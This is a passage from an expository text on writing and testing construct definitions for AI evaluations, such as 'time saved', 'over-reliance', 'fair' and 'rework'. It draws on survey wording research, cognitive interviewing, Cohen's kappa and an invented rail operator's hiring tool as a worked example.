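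It is hard to predict which wordings will matter. In the same experiments, "The military, armaments, and defense" and "National defense" drew almost identical answers, while "Solving the problems of the big cities" scored 26.3 points higher than "Assistance to big cities". Dictionaries don't help much, since none of the nine Smith checked recorded a negative connotation of "welfare". Connotations also change. *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy* describes how "welfare" went from a benign term for all public assistance, social insurance and employment benefits to a narrower, pejorative one.

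Some wordings contain a factual claim. "Halting the rising crime rate" drew on average 10.2 points more support than "Law enforcement", although crime was often not rising. The gap shrank after 1994. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the error as crime fell, but he couldn't test this. An AI vendor who reports a "reduction in human error" similarly implies that people, not the software, made the errors.

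Researchers disagree about why "welfare" gets so little support. Smith's data suggest that the word brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. The three studies in *Hate Welfare But Help the Poor* point to stereotypes of welfare recipients as more responsible for their own poverty. Huber and Paris, cited in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments* (Albertson and Jessee, 2022), argue that people take the two phrases to mean different policies. If so, the two halves of the sample answered different questions, and the wording's ambiguity is as much a problem as its slant.

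A more recent result fits that last explanation. In June 2024 YouGov asked half of 1,105 Americans about "government welfare" and the other half about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. A 40-point gap would have been obvious in samples of that size. YouGov left out the words "to the poor", which may have caused much of the gap in the older experiments. It also asked about 25 named groups of recipients, and a label may matter less when the question makes clear what it covers.

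The same word can also influence some readers more than others. When Albertson and Jessee repeated the classic experiment with 1,590 people, "welfare" moved answers towards "too much" most strongly among people who scored high on a scale of racial resentment. So an HR department that finds its own wording neutral can't assume that a union will too. The operator could show half of a mixed group of readers "over-reliance: 65%" and the other half "wrong placings followed: 65%", with the same definition under each, and ask whether the tool needs changing. If the two halves answer differently, the label is affecting their judgement.

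### Definitions that decide the result

A definition in neutral-sounding language can still favour one side. Suppose the rail operator wants to know how much time the tool saves in a round of 1,000 applications. Without it, screeners spend 12 minutes on each application, or 200 hours in total. With it, they spend 6 minutes on each, or 100 hours, plus 40 hours checking the tool's output and 30 hours learning to use it. That leaves 30 spare hours, which managers fill with other tasks because the screeners' contracts fix their working hours. These figures are invented.

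| Who proposes the definition | What "time saved" means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The fall in time between opening an application and deciding on it | 100 hours |
| Union | The fall in the hours that screeners work | 0 hours |
| Operator's finance team | The fall in staff time for the whole round, including checking and training | 30 hours |

Each definition is precise, and each figure is correct. The vendor measures what its product changes most directly. The union can fairly point out that workers who go home at the same hour as before have gained no time.

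The vendor and the union could both have known their results in advance. A ranked list will nearly always speed up the first decision, even if the ranking is poor. With fixed contracts, the union's figure will be zero for any tool, however good. But the finance team's definition leaves the result open. If checking had taken 80 hours instead of 40, the round would have taken 210 hours, 10 more than without the tool.

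Before they measure anything, the parties can test whether a definition is neutral by each describing a realistic result that would count against their own side. If the vendor can't think of one, its definition already determines the answer.

A definition can unintentionally bias a result. Political scientists have long argued over whether white Americans oppose welfare because they picture recipients as Black or as unwilling to work. Myers and colleagues (2022) found clear support only for the second explanation. But they measured opposition partly by agreement with statements such as "Most people on welfare could get by without it if they really tried." People who think recipients are undeserving will tend to agree with that whatever they think of welfare policy, so the measure of opposition already included the second explanation.

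Zhirkov, Lunz Trujillo and Myers (2023), in *Measuring Support for Welfare Policies*, repeated the study with 1,271 white Americans but asked about spending instead. This time, picturing recipients as Black was also a statistically significant predictor of opposition. The evidence that the change of measure caused this is modest, because the estimates from the two versions did not reliably differ and the surveys were 19 months apart. But Zhirkov and colleagues point out that an analyst who looked only at statistical significance would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two measures.

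### Whether a definition can be free of values

The finance team's definition passes the test, but it still favours the employer. It counts an hour as saved when the employer can use it for something else, whether or not the screener benefits. That is a judgement about whose interests matter, and more careful wording would not remove it.

Such judgements are easy to miss when a definition contains no evaluative words. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest, so the habits of the police affect the score. The tool's documentation nevertheless calls its approach "objective".

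Some concepts are subject to disputes that no definition will end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave art, democracy and the Christian tradition as examples. He held that disagreements about the proper use of such words are genuine, and that good arguments and evidence can sustain them but not resolve them.

He explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The game has no points and no judges, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest group of supporters, and everyone may admit it is the "effective" champion. The other teams' supporters still insist that their own side plays best, and keep trying to win others over.

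Gallie set four conditions for a concept of this kind. It must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank the importance of those parts differently. The achievement must be open to change as circumstances change, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Fifth, people who use the concept must know that others dispute their use of the word, and must have some grasp of the others' criteria.

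"Fair" seems to be a value-laden construct when applied to hiring. The word expresses approval, and it covers several things, including how the operator treats each applicant, who gets the jobs and whether rejected applicants can find out why. People rank these differently, and a tool that analyzes video interviews may raise questions about fairness that nobody asked about paper forms.

Gallie considered the objection that the teams are playing different games, and that the quarrel would stop if each game had its own name. He replied that they are competing at the same game if they all learned it from a common model, such as an admired earlier team, and differ over which features of its play mattered most. In hiring, such a model may be hard to identify. A more practical reply is that separate names help more with "over-reliance" than with "fair". The operator can report lost skills and uncaught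 errors side by side. It can also report two kinds of fairness, but it has to produce one shortlist, so it must choose between them if they favour different applicants.

Jacobs and Wallach apply Gallie's idea to the debate over fairness in computing and argue that many disputes that look mathematical are disputes about values. In the best-known example, COMPAS's critics and its maker used different statistical tests of fairness. Each test rests on a view about what the courts owe defendants, and a better formula would not show which view is right.

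Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, can contain a hidden value judgment. Computer scientists can state the principle precisely if they have a measure of how similar two people are. Suppose one applicant has ten years' experience in a control room, and another has six, followed by four years caring for a parent. Whether they are similar depends on whether the caring years should count against the second applicant, and the formula needs that answer as an input. One influential paper proposes using the best available measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society", so the hardest part of the definition depends on an agreement that may not exist.

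Some traditions in measurement require a single agreed meaning before a measure can count as valid. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the more practical rule that evaluators must state which meaning of fairness they have used, and they don't conclude that fairness is impossible to measure. They also want people to argue about values openly, because arguing in mathematical terms excludes many of the people the system affects.

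### Stating the value premise

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation a "mixed claim" if it is about something, such as health, freedom or well-being, whose definition relies on a standard of what is good. Researchers can test the claim that "commuting lowers well-being", but only after they have decided what it is for someone to do well. The same is true of "the tool hires fairly" and "the tool saves time".

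LSE's *Value-Added Science* distinguishes mixed claims from the more familiar ways in which values enter science, such as the choice of topic or of how much evidence to demand. The distinction matters for evaluators because an auditor can keep her hopes out of the data, set her standard of evidence in advance and report whatever she finds, and her claim about fairness will still be mixed.

The auditor can avoid making the value judgement herself by stating the claim as a conditional, such as "If time saved means staff time freed for other work, the tool saved 30 hours." This makes the judgement visible but leaves it to the board, which must decide whether to accept that definition before it can use the figure to decide on renewing the contract.

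Alexandrova argues that scientists should keep mixed claims and follow rules for using them. Researchers should state the value premises in their measures openly, then check whether those premises are controversial, including among the people the research affects. According to *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a definition of well-being is legitimate if researchers make its value judgements openly, include the relevant parties and attend to conflicts between values. They don't have to find the one true theory first. *Positive psychology is value-laden* goes further, arguing that openness about values can make a field more objective.

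At the rail operator, this check would separate the disputed premises behind "time saved" from the undisputed ones. Probably nobody disputes that time spent correcting the tool's mistakes counts against the time saved, so the operator can state this without defending it. The union does reject the premise that freed time counts as saved even if managers fill it with other work, so the operator has to defend that part of its definition.

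The check has a weakness, however, because someone must decide who counts as affected. Suppose the tool requires a longer application form, which takes each of the 1,000 applicants an extra 20 minutes. Together they would spend about 333 extra hours, more than the staff spend on the whole round. None of the three definitions in the table counts this time, because no applicant helped write them.

### Who writes the definition

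The most serious objection to this is that whoever writes the definition holds power over everyone who has to live with it, and stating the values openly does not take that power away. Branford and Kraft (2026) make this argument about AI benchmarks in *The Benchmark Trap*, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. They argue that the people who set an influential benchmark make choices that look merely technical but decide what other researchers work on and what counts as progress.

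They borrow Young's word "powerlessness" for taking part in something without authority over its terms. It applies to researchers who must compete on scores they did not choose, and to users who must rely on "evaluative machinery one cannot meaningfully contest, audit, or reinterpret". Consultation may not fix this. Branford and Kraft warn that developers may include marginalised groups mainly to improve existing scores or reach new markets, while leaving out those groups' own standards of success.

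One of their examples is Perspective API, an automatic scorer of hateful language. A widely used benchmark relied on it, and its scores became the accepted measure of "toxicity" despite known biases. Many researchers have therefore built their work on a definition they neither wrote nor controlled, and the service is now due to close. In Gallie's terms, Perspective API was the effective champion, but its popularity did not show that it measured toxicity best.

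Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, adds that measuring instruments help to create what they measure, so benchmarks shape what AI models appear to be. Johnson found that LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, gave different answers to nearly equivalent questions about the importance of family, depending on whether they used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". It is hard to say which answer showed the model's real values. People respond to measures too. Jacobs and Wallach note that when American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers began to teach to the test. If the operator adopts the vendor's definition of time saved, its screeners will have a reason to decide quickly and leave the checking to someone else.

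These arguments are mainly theoretical, and Branford and Kraft write about research benchmarks, not contracts. The objection still applies to many deployment claims, because although a large rail operator can refuse a vendor's definition, a small firm that buys the same tool off the shelf probably can't, and neither can an applicant.

The usual reply, which Wallach and colleagues give as a reason for writing definitions down, is that people can challenge an explicit definition much more easily than a hidden one. In a case that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, American health systems used software to pick patients for extra care. The stated aim was to find those with the greatest needs, and the software estimated needs from the cost of care. Because the aim was stated separately from the measure, Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the two. They found that Black patients had worse access to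 care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black.

But researchers needed access to the records to find this, and the patients could hardly have found it themselves. Even people who know exactly how a measure works may be unable to change it. SAS, a software company, publishes the equations of its model for rating teachers by their pupils' test scores. Many districts used such scores in decisions about teachers' jobs, often with no means of appeal. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 under a model of this kind one year and 96 the next. He could see that something was wrong but had no say over the measure.

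The reply therefore shows only that openness is necessary. Branford and Kraft themselves want evaluators to be explicit about their value-laden claims, and regulators to provide places where people can contest and change the terms of an evaluation. Johnson recommends reporting a range of results instead of a single verdict, and showing whose values each reflects. The operator could do this by publishing all three figures for time saved. Readers would then depend less on any one definition, but somebody would still have chosen the three, and the applicants' 333 hours would still be missing.

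A neutral definition can state its value choices, show who made them, and give the people affected a way to reopen them. For the rail operator, the entry might read: "Time saved means staff time freed for other work, whether or not anyone's working day gets shorter. The finance director chose this definition in March. The union objected, and under the union's definition the time saved is zero. Applicants' time is not included. Any of these groups may ask for a review after each hiring round." If a review changes the definition, the operator should also recalculate the old figures so that readers don't mistake a new way of counting for an improvement in the tool.

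## Testing whether people read a definition the same way

The rail operator's entry for "time saved" records who chose the definition and which group objected. It doesn't show whether the finance director and a screener, each reading the entry alone, would count the same hours. If a screener spends half an hour asking a colleague how the tool works, one reader may subtract that as training time, and another may not think to.

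Holmes and colleagues want definitions to be unambiguous, and an organisation can test a definition for this by asking readers what they think it means. Survey researchers have done this with their questions for decades, because they need thousands of respondents to understand each question the same way.

### Ordinary words and borderline cases

Many survey organisations tell interviewers to read each question exactly as written and never to explain it. If someone asks what a word means, the interviewer may only repeat the question or ask for the person's interpretation. The rule keeps interviewers from influencing answers, but it assumes that the words mean the same thing to everyone.

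*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes a laboratory test of that assumption, which Conrad and Schober published in full in 1997. Twenty-two interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews, using 12 questions from government surveys that had official definitions of their key terms. Respondents based their answers on fictional floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every question.

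Half of the scenarios were easy and half were borderline. One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had, and the official definition of a half bathroom requires two fixtures. The floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink in the easy version, and a room with only one fixture in the borderline version. All the interviewers learned the definitions, but only half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to explain them to respondents.

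| | Correct answers, easy cases | Correct answers, borderline cases | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers could not explain terms | 97% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Interviewers could explain terms | 98% | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Someone who looked only at the easy cases would have concluded that everybody understood the questions. Similarly, a manager and a union representative could seem to agree on what "over-reliance" means if they discuss only a screener who never opens an application.

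The researchers deliberately made half of the cases hard, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often people misunderstand questions in everyday life. They later interviewed 227 people from a national telephone sample about their own housing and purchases, and repeated the questions after a week. No interviewer explained anything in the first round. In the second, 22% of answers changed when interviewers could explain the terms, compared with 11% when they could not. One respondent first said that five people lived in her home, including a sister at college. She changed her answer to four when the second interviewer told her that the survey excludes people who are away at school.

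People interpret even simple questions about smoking differently. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked 125 people the questions in a US government tobacco survey, asked what they had taken the terms to mean, and then repeated the questions with standard definitions. Conrad and Schober report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* that respondents differed from the survey's designers on at least one feature of a definition over 59% of the time. When asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana, while others left out cigarettes that they had only puffed on or had not bought themselves. These differences put 10% of respondents in the wrong category, smoker or non-smoker, for the rest of the survey. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a later analysis of 131 interviews about tobacco,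 reports that 12% of respondents changed their answer to that question after they saw a standard definition.

Many of the differences in understanding had no effect on respondents' answers. Respondents whose understanding differed from the designers' changed their answers on the second attempt 45% of the time, and some of those changes may have had other causes, such as better memory. For example, a person who has never smoked anything will correctly answer "no" when asked whether she has smoked cigarettes, whatever she thinks a cigarette is. So an organisation needs its readers to agree only on the features of a definition that could change how they classify a real case or what they conclude from the result.

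### Why readers don't ask

People who misunderstand a term often don't realize it. In the field study, respondents knew they could ask for explanations, but they requested only 4% of the ones they received, and interviewers volunteered the rest.

A definition one click away may not help much either. In a computer version of the laboratory study, respondents could click on a term to see its official definition. They did so in 83% of borderline cases when the researchers told them they would need the definitions to understand the questions correctly, but in 23% when the researchers said only that definitions were available.

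How often people check a definition also depends on why they are reading. Conrad and Schober describe another experiment in which some participants answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms in a house, and others had to find its rent in a table that listed prices by number of bedrooms. In borderline cases, the second group looked up the definition of "bedroom" 47.7% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the first. The second group needed the right answer for their own purposes, while a misunderstanding in a survey affects the researcher. A buyer about to sign a contract is probably more like the second group, and a board member skimming a summary is probably more like the first.

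Small changes in wording can make people less sure they know what a familiar word means. When researchers added an odd detail to a question about how many people lived in a house, saying that live-in servants count, respondents opened the full definition 42.7% of the time, up from 25.0%. The detail was irrelevant to their scenario, but it seems to have made them realize that the question was less simple than it looked. A report on over-reliance could prompt readers to check its definition by putting one surprising exclusion beside the figure, such as "does not measure whether staff can work without the tool".

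### How to pretest a definition

Researchers use cognitive interviewing to find misunderstandings before a survey begins. They ask a few people to answer draft questions and explain how they reached their answers. The National Center for Health Statistics (2018), a US government agency, describes the method as a way to assess construct validity, because it shows what a question actually captures.

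Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, gives the example of someone trying to say how many times he has "talked to a doctor" in the past year. He supposes that chats with his neighbour, who is a doctor, don't count. He has also taken his children to a paediatrician and seen a chiropractor, and is unsure whether to count either. If he had only answered "three", nobody would have known how he read the question or where he was unsure.

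The same method works for the definition of a construct. The rail operator defines over-reliance as following the tool when it places a candidate wrongly on or off the shortlist. It could test this in five steps:

1. Recruit between five and ten people from the groups who will read the results, such as screeners, control room managers, union representatives and board members.
2. Ask each person to read the definition and then explain it in their own words.
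3. Give each person the same dozen cases, most of them borderline, and ask which ones count as over-reliance.
4. After each case, ask what they counted, what they ignored and why.
5. Compare the answers, revise the wording that people read differently, and repeat the test with new people.

One borderline case might be a screener who objects to a candidate in a meeting but gives way when her colleagues want to keep him. Another might be a screener who never looks at the ranking but makes the same mistake as the tool. Readers may differ over whether "following" in the definition means agreeing with the tool or being influenced by it.

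Interviewers have to avoid suggesting an answer. Willis recommends naming all the reasonable possibilities, so an interviewer should ask "Did you count only the ranking, or the chatbot's summaries as well?" rather than "Did you count only the ranking?" Conrad and colleagues warn in the journal *methods, data, analyses* (2025) that probing in cognitive interviews can promote acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question.

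The fourth step matters because a confident answer can hide a misunderstanding. DeMaio, Ciochetto and colleagues (1991), in *Report on Results of Cognitive Interviewing for the CPS Tobacco Use Supplement*, tested an early version of the tobacco questionnaire on 21 people. None of them had difficulty with the question about 100 cigarettes, which later misled about a tenth of respondents. One former smoker had smoked at least a pack a day for nearly ten years, so she would have passed 100 cigarettes under any definition. Her quick "yes" could not show what she thought a cigarette was, though her answers to a set of borderline cases might have.

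The pretest did find other problems. DeMaio and colleagues asked smokers whether they had ever stopped smoking for a day or longer. Three of the six said yes, but they had stopped because they were ill, hung over, short of time or out of money. The researchers advised the survey's designers that if they were interested in deliberate attempts to quit, the question should say so. The designers had to decide what they wanted to know before they could fix the wording.

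They kept the phrase "fairly regularly", which people also read differently. It meant a few cigarettes a day to one person and a pack a day to another, but the question may have been partly about what smokers themselves considered regular. The rail operator could likewise ask screeners whether they feel they rely on the tool "too much" and let each decide what that means. The answers would then measure screeners' opinions of their own reliance, and the operator would have to report them that way.

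Five or ten interviews can show that a misreading exists but not how common it is. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, recommend at least two rounds and cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews in each, but they caution that the results do not usually support statistical estimates. They add that people in a laboratory are likely to think harder than ordinary respondents, so a pretest may miss problems that appear later. To estimate how common a misreading is, an organisation needs a larger sample. The National Center for Health Statistics (2017) used the findings from two rounds of testing to write 21 multiple-choice questions about how people had understood certain items, and added them to the questionnaire.

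In *Conversational Interviewing*, Conrad summarises the field study as evidence that pretesting and rewording alone cannot easily eliminate misunderstandings. People's circumstances vary too much to foresee every borderline case. The operator may therefore also need someone who knows the definition to answer questions after the report comes out. That person will sometimes be wrong, and in the tobacco interviews some attempts at clarification made respondents' understanding worse.

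### Measuring agreement

Once two groups have judged the same cases, the simplest measure of agreement is the share on which they gave the same answer. This can flatter a bad definition, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose that the control room and HR each judge 100 past cases for over-reliance, with these invented results:

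| | HR: yes | HR: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room: yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Control room: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The departments agree on 30 + 40 = 70 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. The control room answers yes half the time and HR answers yes 40% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases and both would say no in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the departments achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

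Kappa does not show why the departments disagree, so the operator has to read the 30 disputed cases. It might find that in 16 of the 20 cases where only the control room said yes, the screener had objected to a candidate who stayed on the shortlist after the meeting. The control room, which will have to work with whoever gets the job, looked at who ended up on the shortlist, while HR looked at whether the screener had noticed the mistake. If both departments accept a new rule that a recorded objection means the screener did not follow the tool, both will answer no in those 16 cases, raising observed agreement to 0.86 and kappa to about 0.70. The operator should then test the revised definition on new cases, since it wrote the rule to fit the old ones.

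Kappa also depends on how common the construct is. Suppose the departments agree that 90 cases are not over-reliance, and each finds five cases that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of cases but on no example of over-reliance, and kappa is about −0.05. If neither department finds any over-reliance, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A report should therefore give the four counts along with kappa.

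A high kappa shows only that the raters agree with each other. The operator could train two HR analysts for a week until they reach 0.90, and a union representative who reads their result might still think "over-reliance" refers to lost skills. Experts may also rate a written definition as clear because they all know something that the intended readers do not. To find out whether outsiders understand a definition as intended, the operator has to include untrained readers in the test.

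Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. Similarly, in Conrad and Schober's field study, *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, people whose interviewers could not explain terms in either interview gave consistent answers largely because they repeated their misunderstandings. They gave the same answer both times in 89% of cases, but only 57% of the purchases they listed in each interview fitted the official definitions. When interviewers could explain terms, 95% of the purchases fitted.

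### What disagreement can mean

Low agreement can result from unclear wording or from real differences in what raters observed, as well as from rater error. *Environmental Profile of a Community's Health (EPOCH)*, a study in which observers recorded features of communities in five countries, contains examples of the first two from tobacco sales. In Brazil and Colombia, observers disagreed about the number of health warnings on cigarette packs, partly because some counted labels and others counted different types of label. The correct method was to count labels, so the same warning on the front and back counted as two. Clearer wording could fix that disagreement. In China, observers disagreed about which pack sizes were available, but they may all have been right, because they had visited different shops and small stalls sold smaller packs or single cigarettes.

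The same problem arises when people label AI outputs as toxic or unsafe, but these raters may also understand a definition and still reject it. An evaluator can find out why raters disagree by checking the possible causes in order. Careless raters tend to miss obvious cases and to contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. If careful raters disagree, the evaluator can ask what each of them counted, revise the wording and see whether they then agree. If they still disagree but can accurately explain each other's readings, they probably hold different views about what ought to count.

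The control room and HR could reach that point if the control room manager understands HR's rule about objections but insists that a bad shortlist is what matters. A clearer definition of "following" won't satisfy him, because he wants a measure of the shortlist. The operator then has to decide whether to report that too.

Averaging can hide a disagreement of this kind. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans people with disabilities by calling them "inspirational". In a hypothetical group of 100 annotators, ten have disabilities. Nine of those ten call such a message demeaning, as do nine of the other 90. The majority vote is 82 to 18 that the message is acceptable, and the evaluator records only that label. If she reports the two groups separately, readers can see that 90% of the annotators with disabilities object to the message, compared with 10% of the others, though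 readers may still disagree about whose judgement should decide.

Labels like these can affect the system as well as the report about it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators' opinions and demographics can influence what a system does, because developers use annotated data to adapt it. If the developer trains on the majority label in this example, the system will learn to treat the message as harmless.

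Explaining a value-laden term may also sway people's answers, which is not a risk with "half bathroom." Conrad and Schober's review found that people vary at least as much in how they interpret terms in questions about attitudes as in questions about facts. But it left open whether an interviewer could explain terms in attitude questions without influencing the opinions people then gave. Similarly, an evaluator who explains "fair" to annotators may persuade them as well as inform them.

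### How people read AI results

Very few experiments seem to have tested whether buyers, workers, auditors or regulators interpret AI evaluation results in compatible ways. This is a serious gap, since compatible interpretation is the main purpose of defining a construct carefully. The survey experiments make it likely that readers also misunderstand familiar words in AI reports, but participants in those experiments were answering questions, mostly about facts, rather than judging someone else's claim.

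Reva Schwartz, one of Holmes's co-authors, recommends in an essay on validity in AI evaluations that evaluators write technical, neutral definitions and pretest them with different groups in different contexts. She adds that AI evaluations rarely include this process. Even the term "AI evaluation" is ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that some people use it for any systematic assessment of a system, including its effects on people, while others mean only benchmark tests. A buyer who reads that a product "passed independent evaluation" may think it means a trial with real staff when the vendor means a set of automated questions.

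Some recent projects plan for different readers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) presents its results at three levels of detail. A plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" summarises which helpful and harmful behaviours a model shows, a second view compares models, and a third gives the definitions, sources and individual judgements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to state which interpretations of a result are valid and which are not, and to record unresolved disputes about those interpretations. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists the risk that users may not understand how it displays scores, and suggests testing the display on the intended users and revising it.

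People can misread even a well-designed label, as they misread the question about 100 cigarettes. An experiment on AI results could borrow the survey researchers' methods. Researchers could recruit 100 HR managers, 100 screeners and 100 auditors, and randomly give a third of each group a report containing only "over-reliance: 65%". Another third would also get the definition, and the rest would get the figure, the definition and four worked borderline cases. Everyone would then judge the same 20 new cases and say what evidence would make them reject the figure.

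If the definition works, the three professions should agree with one another more often when they have it. The researchers could also test whether the worked cases help, and whether readers still object to the 65% once they understand it. Such an objection would be a different and more useful argument.

The rail operator could run a much smaller version before its next board meeting. It could ask the HR director and the union representative whether a screener over-relies on the tool if she catches every mistake in its ranking but cannot produce a shortlist without it. If it had asked them earlier, their different answers would have exposed the misunderstanding before the tool went out of service.

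## How organisations write construct definitions

The rail operator's managers started with only worries, which someone has to turn into a definition before the operator can pretest it. Holmes and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which they call context specification. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes it the first of six stages in an evaluation that ends with long-term monitoring of the system in use.

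### From worries to a Context Brief

A team starts by listing the participants, the system's purpose, other ways people might use it, and the limits and rules that apply. It also gathers the relevant documents and logs. Holmes and colleagues want the participants to include people who choose, use, are accountable for or are affected by the system, as well as people who stand to gain or lose power from the choice of criteria. At the operator, this last group might include a regional HR manager whose budget depends on how the company counts rework.

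Next, the team collects concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and document searches. Some of what it needs is written down, such as hiring policies, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people have from experience and have never recorded. An AI model can summarise the policies and suggest topics to discuss, but the policies are unlikely to show that rushed screeners trust the top of the list. Holmes and colleagues therefore treat interviews and automated searches as complementary. They allow a model to stand in when a team has little access to people, but the team will probably miss much of the tacit knowledge.

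The team then groups and filters the concerns into named constructs and connects each one to things people can observe. The connection is a "linking mechanism", a plausible account of how the system's behaviour leads to an outcome once people use it. For example, a tool's ranking influences which applications screeners open first, and screeners who are short of time may not open the rest, an effect that isn't visible in the tool's scores alone.

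The result is a document called a Context Brief. It records the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints, the decisions ahead, the linking mechanisms, what nobody knows yet and what evidence would help. It also maps each concern to a construct and candidate indicators, but evaluators choose the final metrics later.

The sample brief for the rail operator is short and leaves some things out. Holmes and colleagues count job candidates among the affected groups elsewhere in the example, but the brief lists only HR screeners, the hiring manager and a representative of operations. Its mechanisms and open questions are mostly about over-reliance, and the word "productivity" is its only reference to the worry about rework.

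### One worry worked through

The table below takes that worry further and marks which entries are invented.

| Step | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" | Holmes and colleagues |
| Construct | Productivity | Holmes and colleagues |
| Narrower construct | Rework | Invented |
| Definition | Staff time spent repeating a hiring step that staff had already finished, because the information or ranking they relied on was wrong or incomplete | Invented |
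| Linking mechanism | The tool's criteria miss the skill of managing disruption; a rushed screener accepts the ranking; the hiring manager returns the shortlist and HR screens again | Last step invented, the rest from Holmes and colleagues |
| Indicators | Hours of rework per 100 applications; share of shortlists that hiring managers return | Invented |
| Evidence from computer tests | How often the chatbot misstates a candidate's qualifications, across 500 past applications | Invented |
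| Evidence from use | Time records and observation in ten regions with the tool and ten without | Invented |
| Open question | Whether screeners read the chatbot's summary or the application first | Holmes and colleagues |

Rework and saved time are alternatives in the original question, but a tool can create rework and still save time overall. The operator therefore needs a definition of each, and it already has one for "time saved".

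The definition of rework deliberately does not mention the tool. If rework meant only time spent fixing the tool's mistakes, hiring without the tool would involve none by definition, and almost any tool would appear to add some. Screeners also made mistakes when they read every application by hand, and the comparison has to include those.

The operator would also have to settle some borderline cases. Under this definition, routine checking doesn't count, because nobody is repeating a finished step. A second round of screening doesn't count either if it happens only because the hiring manager changed the job requirements. Counting it would be the kind of error Holmes and colleagues warn about, in which evaluators credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow or people's incentives.

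The two rows on evidence separate in silico testing, which takes place entirely on a computer, from in situ observation, which takes place where people use the system. Suppose a computer test finds that the chatbot misstates qualifications in 20 of the 500 summaries. If screeners read the application first, they might notice each error within a minute, which would take up to 20 minutes in total and require no rework. If they read only the summary and invite the wrong people, each error might require three hours of fresh screening, or 60 hours in total. The test finds a 4% error rate in both cases, and the operator can tell which case applies only by watching screeners work.

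The computer test is still enough for a claim about the chatbot's accuracy, and the operator can repeat it cheaply after every update. Field evidence costs more and is harder to interpret, since hiring managers in one region may be fussier than those in another. Holmes and colleagues choose between the two kinds of evidence based on the linking mechanism rather than ranking them, so a construct that depends on how people behave under pressure needs observation in use.

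### A stricter format

A Context Brief can name a construct without defining every term in it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal document called a concept specification, or "concept spec". It consists of patterns, each describing one way the construct shows up in an AI system's output.

One example is hate-based rhetoric. The first pattern in its definition is text that refers to a TARGET GROUP and conveys a HATE EXPRESSION toward it. Each term in capitals is a slot with a list of permitted values. In one version, the target group has nine possible values, including religion, disability and age, and the hate expression has four: slurs, negative stereotypes, dehumanisation and demonisation. This one pattern therefore covers 36 combinations. Further patterns cover other forms, such as calls for harm against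 a group.

Each pattern also defines its key terms, such as "protected characteristic", and names the theories or policies behind it. Each slot value should have its own definition, with examples or rules for what to include and exclude. The definition of dehumanisation, for instance, would include calling migrants a plague but exclude calling locusts a plague on crops. Someone who disagrees with the definition can then object to a particular entry, for example by asking why the protected characteristics include caste but not political belief.

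### Letting AI write the first draft

Writing a concept spec by hand takes a lot of reading and argument, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could produce a useful draft. They compared three specs for each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (roughly, how empathetic a chatbot's replies are).

The first spec came from a single prompt that explained the task, the format and the criteria for a good spec. The second came from a multi-agent system. Its agents wrote a literature report, played a panel of experts who debated the concept over several rounds, and then drafted and criticised the spec. For hate-based rhetoric, the panel had eleven members, including a human-rights lawyer and a content moderator. The researchers made the third, a reference spec, by translating an existing paper's definitions into the new format.

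One expert scored all three specs for hate-based rhetoric and another scored those for digital empathy, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each spent about 15 hours on the task. The worksheet describes clarity as allowing "unambiguous interpretation between teams and stakeholders", which is close to what Holmes and colleagues ask of a construct.

| | Hate-based rhetoric: direct / multi-agent / reference | Digital empathy: direct / multi-agent / reference |
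|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Connection to observable things | 2 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |

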